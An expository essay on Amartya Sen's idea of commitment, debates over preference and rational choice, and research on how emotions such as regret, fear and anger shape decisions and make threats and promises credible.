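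The apple example is weaker than the torture example. In a chapter on the apples, Peacock describes A as following a norm and explains why Geoffrey Brennan (not the Brennan who criticised multiple utilities) doubted that the story demonstrates commitment. A's anger also fits a less flattering explanation, which is that he offered B the choice expecting B's good manners to leave him the large apple.

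### Why a committed choice may be bad for the chooser

Suppose a nurse turns down a job that pays £5,000 a year more. She may stay because she enjoys her present work, or because her patients depend on her and she thinks it would be wrong to leave them. In either case, an economist who assumes that people choose whatever is best for them will conclude that something about her present job is worth at least £5,000 a year to her. He might add that she doesn't need a pay rise, since the job already compensates her in other ways. He may be right if she stays because she enjoys the work, but if she stays because she thinks leaving would be wrong, she may be £5,000 a year worse off and get nothing in return.

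Sen therefore says that commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and her welfare. In *Rational Fools* he suggests defining a committed choice as one that a person believes will give her less welfare than another available option. He extends the definition to cases where duty and interest coincide. A shopkeeper who gives the right change may also be doing what is best for her business, but her choice still counts as committed if she would have done the same in at least one situation where cheating would have left her better off.

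Requiring only one such situation makes the test easy to pass. A shopkeeper who counts out change from habit, without thinking about honesty, would probably pass it. Peacock offers a better criterion, the reason for the choice rather than its expected effect on the chooser's welfare. On his reading, the nurse could expect staying to make her happier and still act from commitment, provided that happiness was not her reason for staying. The disadvantage is that her reason is harder for an observer to discover than what she chose or how much worse off it left her.

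In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd argues against the sceptical view that people's reason for acting is always self-interest in the end. On that view, people keep promises, for example, because others will deal with them only if they seem trustworthy. Her first argument is that people sometimes feel moved by something other than a desire. This is weak evidence, because people often flatter themselves about their motives. Her second argument is stronger. Economists once had a methodological reason to avoid talk of motives, since they wanted to work only with observable choices. Once they use motives to explain choices, they have no theoretical reason to insist that self-interest is the only one.

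Commitment is not always admirable. Cudd notes that Sen counts loyalty to a class, a community or an occupation as commitment, and that people may make sacrifices for a group whose cause is bad. She also mentions oppressed people who come to believe they deserve second-class treatment. They too may put their own welfare aside.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Sen thought commitment could leave everyone better off, including the people who act on it. For example, two farmers, Ana and Ben, share a drainage ditch. Each can spend a day clearing it or leave the work to the other. The numbers below stand for each farmer's own welfare, with Ana's first.

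| | Ben clears | Ben skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana clears** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ana skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben clears, Ana gets 4 by skipping and 3 by clearing. If Ben skips, she gets 1 by skipping and 0 by clearing. Skipping is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So if both pursue their own welfare, both skip and get 1, although they would each get 3 if both cleared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to confess.

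Enough sympathy would solve the problem. Suppose Ana's welfare rises by a fraction *w* of whatever Ben gets. If Ben clears, she gets 3 + 3*w* by clearing and 4 by skipping. If he skips, she gets 4*w* by clearing and 1 + *w* by skipping. In both cases she does better by clearing once *w* exceeds one third. If Ben feels the same way about her, both will clear. But then they are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by clearing.

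Sen's solution leaves the farmers' welfare as it is. He asks what would happen if they acted as if they ranked the outcomes differently. Here is Ana's real ranking of the four outcomes, with two others she might act on.

| Ana's ranking | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Only Ben clears | Both clear | Neither clears | Only Ana clears |
| Conditional | Both clear | Only Ben clears | Neither clears | Only Ana clears |
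| Unconditional | Both clear | Only Ben clears | Only Ana clears | Neither clears |

If Ana acts on the conditional ranking, she clears when she expects Ben to clear and skips when she expects him to skip. If Ben does likewise, both clear if they trust each other, but both may still skip if they don't. Sen called a game with these rankings an assurance game, because each player needs only assurance that the other will clear. If both act on the unconditional ranking, they clear whether or not they trust each other.

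In either successful case, the farmers ignore their real rankings and each gets 3 by those rankings, instead of the 1 that acting on them would have given. An economist who watched them work would wrongly infer that each would rather help than leave the other to do it all. In fact, each would still be better off skipping the work while the other cleared.

This does not give Ana a selfish reason to change her behaviour. If she clears unconditionally and Ben follows his real ranking, she gets 0 and he gets 4. She would do best to convince Ben that she will clear, and then skip. The example shows that two people can benefit from sharing a moral code, but it does not explain why either should keep to it when the other already does. An emotion such as guilt might hold Ana to the code, but commitment in Sen's sense is the reason she acts on, whatever keeps her to it.

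### Rankings of rankings

The farmers' example raises the question of which ranking a person should act on. Sen proposed that people can rank the rankings themselves. One moral view might put the unconditional ranking first, the conditional one next and Ana's real one last. On that view, Ana could improve by moving from her real ranking to the conditional one, even though she would still fall short of the ideal.

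In standard theory, a single preference ranking represents what a person chooses, what is in her interest, and often what she thinks ought to happen. Sen called someone with only this one ranking a rational fool. He imagined two such people meeting. One asks the way to the station. The other points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The first man agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable.

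People often express a ranking of rankings when they talk about their own tastes. A smoker, for example, may wish she enjoyed cigarettes less. Her purchases show that she ranks smoking above abstaining, but not that she would rather have the opposite ranking. A doctor or policymaker would want to know this before deciding whether a smoking ban harms her.

The main difficulty is that Sen does not explain when the higher ranking prevails. If it always did, nobody would wish for different tastes, because they would already be acting on the ranking they thought best. If it prevails only sometimes, a theorist needs to say when, and may then be able to combine the whole structure into one final ranking of actions. That final ranking would predict the smoker's next purchase as well as Sen's structure does. It would be less useful for predicting whether she will join a programme to quit, unless the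 theorist adds her wish to the model as a separate fact.

### The last apple in the bowl

Sen also argued that following a norm can upset the consistency that economists look for in choices. The guest who leaves the last apple out of politeness, but would have taken one of two, violates the weak axiom. He also violates a simpler condition, which Sen called property alpha and others call contraction consistency. It requires that a person who chooses an option from a large menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still includes it. Sen illustrated the condition with the example that if the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, he must also be the champion of Pakistan.

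The guest's choices look like this:

- From {no apple, apple 1, apple 2}, she chooses apple 1.
- From {no apple, apple 1}, she chooses no apple.

She chooses apple 1 from the larger menu but not from the smaller one, which violates property alpha. Her choice is menu-dependent, meaning that how she ranks two options depends on what else is available. No single ranking of these three options can produce both choices.

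Sometimes a menu matters because it carries information. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have declined if the acquaintance had offered him tea or cocaine. He would learn something about his host from the second invitation, and a standard model can account for that by changing his beliefs. In the earlier example, the guest learns nothing about apples when one is removed, but the meaning of taking one changes.

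If the observer again lists the last apple as a separate option, the guest has a consistent ranking:

one of several apples > no apple > the last apple

The choices no longer violate property alpha, which applies only when the same option appears on both menus. "One of several apples" on the larger menu is now a different option from "the last apple" on the smaller one.

Sen accepts that a full description of an outcome may include how it came about. But if taking one of two apples always counts as a different option from taking one of three, no option ever appears on two menus, and any set of choices satisfies the consistency condition. To avoid this, a theorist needs a rule about which differences count. John Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only when it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule excludes frivolous redescriptions, but it requires the theorist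 to decide which reasons are good ones before using the axioms to test anyone's consistency.

Menu-dependence doesn't prove that the guest acts from commitment. She may hate to look greedy, in which case leaving the apple is best for her own welfare. We would learn more from what she does alone in the kitchen when she knows that another guest has yet to eat.

### Can someone act on a goal that isn't hers?

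Sen's more radical claim is that commitment, unlike sympathy, conflicts with the assumption that a person's only goal is her own welfare. Sympathy conflicts only with the assumption that her welfare depends on her own life alone. Sen thought that commitment could also conflict with what he called self-goal choice, the assumption that her choices serve only her own goals, whatever they are.

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes commitments that modify a person's goals from commitments that displace them. A woman who joins a campaign to clean up a river may give up her weekends for it. Her commitment has given her a new goal, which she pursues as efficiently as she can. This is consistent with the minimal version of rational choice. With a displacing commitment, she would set her own goals aside and act on someone else's goal without adopting it. Sen gives an example in *The Idea of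 Justice* (2009). An air passenger is enjoying the sun through her window when her neighbour asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his screen and play a computer game. She thinks the game is a silly waste of time, but she lowers the shade.

In *Construing Sen on commitment* (2005), Pettit asks how Sen can accept such cases at all. His objection runs roughly as follows:

1. To act intentionally is to want something and do what one believes will bring it about.
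2. Whatever a person wants and acts to bring about is one of her goals, if only for the moment.
3. So every intentional act serves some goal of the person who performs it.
4. A goal-displacing commitment would be an intentional act that served none of that person's goals.
5. So nobody ever acts on a goal-displacing commitment.

On this view, the passenger formed the goal of letting her neighbour see his screen. Pettit suspects that Sen overlooked this because he assumed that people who act on beliefs and desires can reason only from standing goals that fit together into a system. Commitment in Sen's sense then means forming a new goal, perhaps for a single occasion, that puts another person's good first.

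Sen (2005) defends his position in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?* He credits Gary Becker and others with broadening the idea of self-interest, but argues that a person can have good reason to pursue objectives other than self-interest. She can also follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of her own goals, even when those goals are unselfish. Living in a society gives her reasons to consider other people's goals. So the passenger can let her neighbour pursue his goal because he is entitled to some consideration, even if she does not want him to achieve it.

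The disagreement is about premise 2. The premise is trivially true if the passenger's goal is simply whatever she is trying to do. In a fuller sense, though, a goal is a result that a person wants and will look for ways to achieve. If the neighbour's game were her goal in this sense, she might offer to swap seats when the glare persisted, or lend him her charger when his battery ran low. Instead, she only does what he asks and goes back to her book.

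Rules against lying show the difference more clearly. Suppose a woman could prevent five lies by telling one. She should tell it if her goal is that people tell fewer lies, but she won't if she follows a rule against lying. Pettit can describe her goal in following the rule as "that I do not lie now", so premise 2 still holds. But this goal only restates the rule, and it refers to her and the present moment in a way that "fewer lies" does not. Philosophers call reasons that refer to the agent in this way agent-relative, and Peacock argues that commitment is connected to them in a way Sen never made explicit.

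Whether every act serves a goal is largely a question about words, but whether people treat some considerations as limits on what they may do, rather than as results to promote, affects how they behave. If one lie would prevent five, a woman who wants fewer lies told will tell it, while a woman who refuses to lie will not.

Cudd states Pettit's challenge as a dilemma, in which a committed act is not really the person's own if its motive comes from outside her, but serves one of her goals after all if the motive comes from inside. She answers with what she calls tacit commitment, a norm that regulates a person's behaviour without her consciously adopting it. Someone who joins the back of a queue may have no goal of treating the others fairly and may never have considered pushing in, yet joining the queue is still her own act. She resembles Etzioni's butcher, who hardly thinks of selling pork.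 Tacit commitment supports only part of Sen's claim, though, because many of his best cases are deliberate, including the woman who acts against torture and knows exactly why she does so.

### What "preference" means

Sen said that a committed person may choose against her preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman thinks this misdescribes her. He proposes that economists use "preference" only for a ranking of options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, including her duties. Under this definition, the nurse prefers to stay, although she expects the other job to be better for her. Her commitment is one of the reasons for that preference, so she does not choose against her preferences when she acts on the commitment.

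According to *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking*, Hausman also objects that Sen's "usual sense" of preference is not usual among economists. In that sense, a person prefers one option to another only if she thinks she will be better off with it. Sen has replied to calls for a single meaning that economists need several and should simply be aware of which one they are using.

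This dispute is mostly about words. Sen can say that the nurse's commitment overrides her preference, and Hausman that it shapes her preference, but both expect her to stay and both deny that her choice shows she is better off. The same is true of the claim, common among game theorists, that Ana and Ben were never in a prisoner's dilemma if they both cleared the ditch. The claim is correct if the numbers in the table must reflect everything that motivates the players. But those numbers would then no longer measure welfare, and the theorist would need a second table to show that each farmer gained 2 by cooperating.

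Hausman's definition is clearer than Sen's and keeps the ordinary connection between preferring something and choosing it. But anyone who adopts it can no longer infer "it is better for her" from "she prefers it", which is the inference Sen most wanted to block. Economists make that inference whenever they treat people's choices as a measure of how well off they are. Whether it is safe in a particular case depends on why people chose as they did, which no definition can settle.

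### Acting as one of a group

Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, accepts that committed action is real and tries to explain why it is rational. In *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), she argues that a person must settle whether she is acting as an individual or as part of a group before she can tell which principle of choice is rational. For Anderson, acting from commitment means acting on a principle that it is rational for *us* to adopt. If Ana thinks of herself as a lone individual, she asks "What should I do?", and the answer is to skip the work. If she thinks of herself and Ben as a unit, she asks "What should we do?" Clearing the ditch together gives both of them more than leaving it, so Ana does her part.

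This account needs neither sympathy nor an as-if ranking. Ana may dislike Ben, and she doesn't have to pretend that her interests are different. The account also makes Etzioni's idea that people see themselves both as individuals and as members of communities more concrete, because it describes how membership could change a decision.

An individualist will answer that Ana still has to decide alone, without control over Ben. Let *q* be the chance that he clears. Her expected welfare is 3*q* if she clears and 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1 if she skips, so skipping is better by 1 however much she trusts him. Anderson does not dispute the arithmetic, but she claims that it answers the wrong question for someone acting as part of a pair. The individualist wants to know what entitles Ana to ask the other question, when she bears the loss if Ben doesn't ask it too.

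The two sides disagree about more than vocabulary, because they give Ana opposite advice. Experiments can at least test whether people reason as Anderson describes. If they do, they should cooperate more with members of their own group, even when the payoffs are the same. But that result would not be conclusive, because people may also feel more sympathy for members of their group, and a large enough *w* would also make them cooperate more.

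Anderson must also explain which groups a person has reason to identify with. The table for the ditch also fits two companies that can each keep prices high or undercut the other. If their managers ask "What should we do?", they will keep prices high and get 3 each instead of 1, at their customers' expense.

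## How emotion enters a decision

Sen classified choices by the reasons behind them, but his classification doesn't explain how a feeling affects someone while she is deciding. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have knee surgery. The thought of the surgeon's knife makes her queasy. She is still angry about a parking ticket she got outside the clinic. She also expects that if she refuses the operation and her knee gets worse, she will bitterly regret it.

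Her queasiness is an integral emotion, because the decision itself causes it. Her anger is an incidental emotion, carried over from something else. Pham (2007) reviews decades of experiments on these two kinds in *Emotion and Rationality*. The regret is an anticipated emotion. Pfister and Böhm (2008) explain in *The multiplicity of emotions* that an anticipated emotion is a belief about what one will feel later, so she need not feel any regret now. Some psychologists call integral emotions "anticipatory", which is easy to confuse with "anticipated".

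Anticipated regret is the easiest emotion to include in a utility function. It is one more consequence of refusing the operation, like a stiff knee, so an economist can give it a number and add it to the sum. Integral emotion can be included only in part. If the woman dreads the operation for three weeks beforehand, those weeks are a consequence too. But her dread may also make a complication seem more likely than her doctor has told her, or stop her caring how likely it is, and then the economist has to change more than the list of consequences. Incidental emotion is the hardest to include. Her anger about the parking ticket has nothing to do with her knee, so a model can match its effect only by giving her one utility function for when she is angry and another for when she is calm.

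### Regret as a consequence

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory, in which people consider how they will feel when they learn what the other option would have brought. Suppose options A and B pay a₁ and b₁ in one set of circumstances, a₂ and b₂ in another, and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The value of choosing A when B was the alternative is

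V(A, B) = p₁ × [u(a₁) + R(u(a₁) − u(b₁))] + p₂ × [u(a₂) + R(u(a₂) − u(b₂))] + …

The term R adjusts each outcome for regret. It is zero when the two options turn out equally well and negative when A turns out worse. (In the full theory R can also be positive, for the pleasure of having chosen well, but the example below leaves that out.)

Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and the gambles pay as follows.

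| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| B | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| C | £30 | £10 | £20 |

If each pound counts as one unit of utility and regret equals the square of the shortfall, divided by 20, then missing out on £10 lowers her utility by 5 units through regret, and missing out on £20 lowers it by 20. Regret therefore grows faster than the shortfall.

If she chooses A over B, her payoffs minus regret are 10 − 5 = 5 on red, 20 − 5 = 15 on white and 30 on blue, which average 16.7. If she chooses B over A, they are 20 on red, 30 on white and 10 − 20 = −10 on blue, which average 13.3. So she chooses A, whereas without regret she would be indifferent, since both gambles average 20.

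By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to the third gamble, C, because C risks a shortfall of £20 on white, and she prefers C to A, because A risks a shortfall of £20 on red. Since she also prefers A to B, her preferences form a cycle, which no utility function over the three gambles can represent. Loomes and Sugden did not regard this cycle as irrational. As with the last apple in the bowl, a theorist can remove it by redescribing the options, for example by listing a prize as "£10 when I could have had £20", but one choice is then less useful for predicting the next.

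There is reasonable evidence that people compare outcomes in this way. Pham reports that winning $10 in a gamble pleases people more if they could have lost $5 than if they could have lost only $1. *How do emotions respond to outcome values and influence choice?* (Grimani, Yemiscigil and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of choices between sure amounts and gambles. Anticipated feelings and feelings at the time of choosing both helped to explain what people chose, but immediate feelings explained more. This doesn't prove that immediate feelings caused the choices, because someone who already prefers the gamble may report a warmer feeling about it for that reason.

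People can also mispredict their emotions. Pfister and Böhm note that people are not especially good at judging what will make them happy. The woman with the bad knee might have the operation to avoid a regret that would have faded in a week. Her choice would still maximise expected utility as she saw it, but it would be based on a poor prediction of how she would feel.

### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

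The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that feelings also guide choices without deliberate forecasting. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, the brain stores an emotion together with the memory of whatever caused it. When a person encounters the cause again, the emotion returns as a bodily feeling that draws her towards it or puts her off. A man who once got food poisoning from oysters may feel slightly sick when he sees them on a menu, and order something else without thinking about the odds of falling ill again.

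Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with the Iowa gambling task. The player repeatedly draws cards from four decks and has to find out by experience which are worth choosing. In the standard version, ten cards from each deck bring these results:

| Deck | Gain per card | Losses over ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five losses, $1,250 in all | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One loss of $1,250 | −$250 |
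| C | $50 | Five losses, $250 in all | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One loss of $250 | +$250 |

Decks A and B pay twice as much per card as the other decks, but anyone who keeps drawing from them loses money. The researchers compared healthy players with patients who had emotional deficits from damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. The patients drew more from decks A and B and ended up with less money.

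The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. As the game went on, healthy players began to sweat more just before they drew from a bad deck, apparently before they could explain what was wrong with it. The patients showed no such change. Damasio proposed that early losses had given the healthy players a bodily warning that steered them to the better decks, and that the patients had not acquired one.

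Later studies weakened this explanation. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players about the decks in more detail and, as Pham reports, found that they knew more than the original researchers had supposed. A player who knows that decks A and B lose money doesn't need an unconscious signal to avoid them. The sweating may also have a simpler cause. A and B have the largest losses as well as the worst averages, so a player could be nervous about losing $1,250 whether or not her nerves affect which card she takes.

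Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suggested a rival explanation in 2005, that the patients do badly because they have trouble reversing what they learn at the start. The $100 decks look good in the early rounds, and a player has to unlearn that impression once the big losses arrive. If a lack of emotion were the whole problem, we would also expect psychopaths, who tend to have weak emotional reactions, to do badly at the task, but they do not do so consistently.

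A different game reversed the result. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, had patients and healthy people make 20 rounds of investment decisions in which taking the risk paid better on average. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion earned more than either healthy participants or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The other two groups grew more reluctant to invest after winning or losing money in a round.

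Fear helps in the Iowa task, where the frightening decks are the bad ones, but it hurt players in the investment game, where the frightening choice was the good one. Pham concludes that the evidence supports only a weaker and "relatively mundane" version of Damasio's hypothesis, in which feelings about an option push people towards or away from it and respond strongly to what happened last time. I find this convincing. How well such feelings guide a person depends on whether what frightens her is actually bad for her, and in both games the experimenters decided that in advance.

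### Feelings about risk

Expected utility theory treats how bad an outcome would be separately from how likely it is. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued that people also respond to risks with immediate fear, anxiety or dread, and that these reactions can differ from their considered view of the danger. One reason is that people fear what they can picture, and a nervous traveller imagines the same plane crash whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten million. Pham cites a 1972 experiment in which people who knew when a threat was due showed the same level of stress whether its probability was 5, 50 or 100 per cent.

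Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, predicted that people would be less sensitive to intermediate probabilities when a prize or penalty aroused strong feelings. They asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35 per cent chose the kiss. When people imagined having only a 1 per cent chance of getting the prize they picked, 70 per cent chose the kiss.

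Expected utility theory does not allow this reversal. If someone values getting nothing at 0 and prefers the money, then u($50) > u(kiss), and so 0.01 × u($50) > 0.01 × u(kiss). They should still prefer the money when each prize has a 1% chance. But with 20 people in each group, the whole effect was a difference of seven people.

Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample of 7,218 participants and did not reproduce the effect. The kiss was chosen by 51 per cent when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. More people chose the certain kiss than in the original experiment, so the kiss had not become less attractive. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists no other replication.

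Another of the original experiments measured how much people would pay to avoid a loss. Someone who multiplies outcomes by their probabilities would pay up to $0.20 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $20, and up to $19.80 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. People in the experiment paid much more to avoid the likelier loss. But when the threat was an electric shock, Pham reports, they paid little more to avoid a high chance of it than a low one. Klein and colleagues did not repeat this experiment, and because the kiss result did not hold up when they tested it again, I would not put much weight on this result alone.

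Experiments with medicines give the idea better support. In a typical design, the researchers ask what a person would pay to avoid each of several side effects. They then compare her choices between drugs with her choices between gambles that carry the same amounts as money losses. Suppose she would pay $100 to avoid hallucinations and $40 to avoid insomnia, and has two drugs to choose from:

- Drug A has a 10 per cent chance of causing hallucinations, an expected loss of 0.1 × $100 = $10.
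- Drug B has a 90 per cent chance of causing insomnia, an expected loss of 0.9 × $40 = $36.

With the equivalent sums of money, she would do better to take the first gamble. But if she thinks only about which side effect is worse, she will choose drug B. Philips, Pachur and colleagues (2025) call this difference an affect gap in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* When outcomes arouse strong feelings, people often avoid risk more and make worse decisions, judged by expected value. A model in which people compare outcomes and ignore probabilities can reproduce these choices, though Philips and colleagues say that why people switch is not yet understood.

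The comparison may be flawed, because people find it hard to put a price on hallucinations and the woman may mind them more than her figure of $100 suggests. If avoiding them is worth $500 to her, drug A has an expected loss of $50, and she can weigh the probabilities and still be right to take drug B. The experiments show that people treat medicines differently from money, but the reason is less clear.

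Feelings can also affect what people believe about a risk. According to one account, the affect heuristic, people consult a general feeling about something when they judge its dangers and benefits. If they learn that a technology is riskier than they thought, they like it less, and then also judge it less useful. Melissa Finucane and colleagues reported this effect in 2000. Efendic (2021) repeated the test in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* and found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and judged benefits for three technologies in two well-powered studies. This finding has therefore held up much better than the one about kisses. It fits poorly with models that treat a person's beliefs and desires as separate inputs, because her liking for the technology has already influenced her beliefs about it.

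### Fear, anger and passing moods

If the woman's anger at the parking ticket affects her choice about her knee, it may matter that she is angry rather than frightened. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported in 2001 that fearful people judge risks to be higher than angry people do and avoid them more, although both emotions are unpleasant and arousing. They proposed that fear comes with a sense of uncertainty and lack of control, while anger comes with a sense of certainty and control. An angry patient might therefore underestimate the chance of complications and agree to the operation.

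Sadness and anxiety may differ in a similar way. In experiments by Rajagopal Raghunathan and Pham, anxious people tended to choose low-risk, low-reward options, while sad people tended to choose high-risk, high-reward ones. Pham's explanation is that anxious people want to reduce uncertainty, whereas sad people want to replace something they have lost.

The wider evidence on moods and risk is inconsistent. Pham cites a 2001 meta-analysis that found virtually no correlation between risky sexual behaviour and lasting tendencies to anger, sadness or anxiety. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki found that prompting people with a positive or negative experience had no systematic effect on the risks they took. The results also cast doubt on the idea that people take fewer risks in bad economic times because they are afraid. However, participants who felt better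 took more risks, whatever the prompt.

Bennett (2024), in *Chasing emotional losses*, found the opposite. In two experiments, with 329 and 524 participants, people frequently reported how they felt during a gambling task, and they took more risks when they felt worse. They may have been trying to win back a good mood. Together, Bennett's and Alempaki's results make it hard to believe in any general rule that bad moods make people cautious, or reckless. They don't refute Lerner and Keltner, who compared two unpleasant emotions with each other.

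People tend to attribute a feeling to whatever they are attending to, but they usually stop once they notice its real cause. A nurse who asked the woman about the parking ticket might remove its effect on her decision. Researchers can use such reminders to distinguish a mood from a preference, since a preference about the knee should remain afterward.

### What calm people expect of themselves

The economist George Loewenstein has pointed out that hunger, pain, craving and sexual arousal make immediate relief seem far more important than anything that comes later. People find these states hard to imagine when they are calm, so they tend to underestimate how much the states will change what they want. For example, a smoker who has just had a cigarette may sincerely plan to refuse the next one because he underestimates how strongly he will crave it.

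In a well-known 2005 study, Dan Ariely and Loewenstein asked male students about hypothetical sexual situations, either in an ordinary state or while aroused. The aroused men said they would be more willing to use unethical means to get sex and less willing to take precautions. If the calm answers were honest predictions, they were wrong in a way that could do serious harm. The size of the effect is less certain, because the study was small, included only men and relied on what they said they would do. Larger experiments would have to confirm it, preferably by observing real choices and having the same people predict their own later behaviour.

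Distress can have a similar effect. Pham reports studies in which unhappy dieters overate and unhappy smokers relapsed. Research by Dianne Tice and colleagues suggests that such people can still control themselves but put feeling better now ahead of their other goals.

It is hard to say whether the smoker's plan or her lapse reveals her preference. A model can predict both by treating the craving as part of her circumstances, with one ranking of her options for when she is calm and another for when she has the craving. But the calm ranking should not automatically count as her true preference. A person who has forgotten how much an injury hurts, for example, may be a worse judge of whether to accept painkillers than the same person in pain.

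### When an emotion can be called rational

Emotion can lead people to make choices that look like errors. In one experiment that Pham describes, people offered more for flight insurance against death by terrorism than for insurance against death from any cause, although the second policy covers terrorism too. In another, people who saw pandas represented vividly gave no more to save four than to save one. Anxious people sometimes choose before they have looked at every option.

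But setting feelings aside does not always make people more consistent. In experiments by Leonard Lee and Ariely, conditions that made people rely more on their feelings also made their choices between products more transitive. People who had to give reasons for liking a poster before they chose one were later less satisfied with it than people who simply chose. For expensive products such as camcorders, feelings about the product predicted long-term satisfaction better than beliefs about its usefulness. These experiments date from the same period as the one about the kiss, so some may not replicate. Still, they support the view that integral emotions often carry information about what a person values, including things she can't easily put into words. Incidental emotions are a much weaker guide because their causes are unrelated to the decision, as a parking ticket is to a decision about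 a knee.

Pfister and Böhm go further and object to treating emotion as an outside force acting on an otherwise unemotional process. Citing Damasio, they suggest that people might be unable to decide at all without emotion. They say emotions supply information about pleasure and pain, speed up urgent choices, direct attention to what is relevant, and help people stick to their decisions. The evidence for these four roles is stronger than the evidence that nobody could choose without emotion. Damasio's patients did make choices, and when researchers gave similar patients single choices between lotteries, with no feedback to learn from, they were no more impulsive or inclined to take risks than other people.

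A choice may also depend on emotion in a more modest way. Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, asks whether emotions can supplement rationality where it gives no definite answer. A person choosing between helping two more people learn to read and helping two more people live to sixty may have no ranking of the two. Sorrow for a friend who died young could settle the choice. Her preferences would neither make that choice a mistake nor explain it. A coin toss could also have settled it, so the sorrow has an advantage only if it draws her attention to something that really matters about the choice.

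Whether an emotion is rational depends partly on the standard, and Pham distinguishes three. Logical rationality requires sound and consistent reasoning, and the people who overpaid for terrorism insurance fail this test. Material rationality requires choices that serve the person's objectives and self-interest. Ecological rationality covers behaviour that serves moral standards, society or an evolutionary purpose. Pham's example is a bystander who tackles an armed mugger to save a stranger, against her material self-interest. Anger at an unfair offer can be ecologically rational in the same way.

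Pham's second standard combines serving one's objectives with serving one's own interests, which Sen took care to separate. If the bystander's objective is to save the stranger, tackling the mugger serves it, even though it is bad for her. She therefore counts as rational without Pham's third, ecological standard. That standard is also very broad, since an emotion might have helped our ancestors survive without giving anyone a reason to act on it today. Pham's categories are harder to defend than his conclusion that any sweeping statement that emotion is rational or irrational would mislead.

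More usefully, Pfister and Böhm ask whether the emotion is appropriate to its object. Fear is rational if its object is dangerous, and hope is rational if what we hope for would make us happy. The woman's queasiness is appropriate if the operation often goes wrong, but not if it is as safe as having a tooth out. Her doctor can help her judge by telling her the complication rate. This test is harder to apply to the daughter who feels that a care home would mean abandoning her father, because whether her guilt is appropriate depends on what she owes him, which she can't look up.

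## How anger and guilt make threats and promises credible

An emotion can also help a person by affecting how other people act. Suppose a woman selling her house tells a buyer that she will take it off the market if he offers less than £300,000, but she would rather sell for £280,000 than keep it. A buyer who knows this will ignore the threat and offer £280,000, and she will accept. But if a low offer would make her so angry that she would refuse to sell to him, he does better to offer £300,000.

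Promises have the same problem. Suppose a woman asks a friend to lend her £100 to stock a market stall. She will turn the £100 into £300, and she promises to pay him back £150. Once she has the £300, she will be £150 richer if she breaks her promise. If her friend expects her to do that, he won't lend her anything, and they will both miss out. But if he can tell that she would feel too guilty to cheat him, he will lend her the money and make £50.

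This is the commitment problem. Nobody believes a threat or promise if the person who made it will do better by not carrying it out. The economist Thomas Schelling's answer, in 1960, was that people can gain by limiting their own freedom. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, give the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army to convince the enemy that it won't retreat. The burnt bridges are a commitment device, meaning anything that makes it costly or hard to go back on a threat or promise. (Commitment in Sen's sense is something else, a reason for acting.)

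Schelling saw that an uncontrollable temper could work in the same way. The economist Jack Hirshleifer developed the idea in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), as did Robert Frank in *Passions within Reason* (1988). Frank argued that natural selection had shaped emotions such as anger and guilt partly because they solve commitment problems. In Collins's summary, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) uses the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage when people need someone they can trust.

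### A game with one offer

Researchers often study this problem with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money with another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split it that way, but if she refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose they have $10 to split and the proposer must offer a whole number of dollars. A responder who wants only money will accept $1, since it is better than nothing. A proposer who also wants only money will therefore offer $1 and keep $9. The responder could threaten to refuse anything under $3, but the proposer would not believe her. Now suppose he knows that low offers make her angry enough to refuse them.

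| Offer | Proposer keeps, if she only wants money | Proposer keeps, if she refuses anything under $3 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | $0 |
| $3 | $7 | $7 |
| $4 | $6 | $6 |

He does best to offer the angry responder $3. She accepts, so her temper has earned her $2 without costing her anything.

Her temper helps her only if proposers can see it. A proposer who mistakes her for a placid person will offer $1, and she will refuse it and get nothing. If a share *d* of proposers recognise her temper and offer $3, she earns 3*d* dollars on average. A placid responder earns $1, so she does better with a temper only if more than a third of proposers recognise it.

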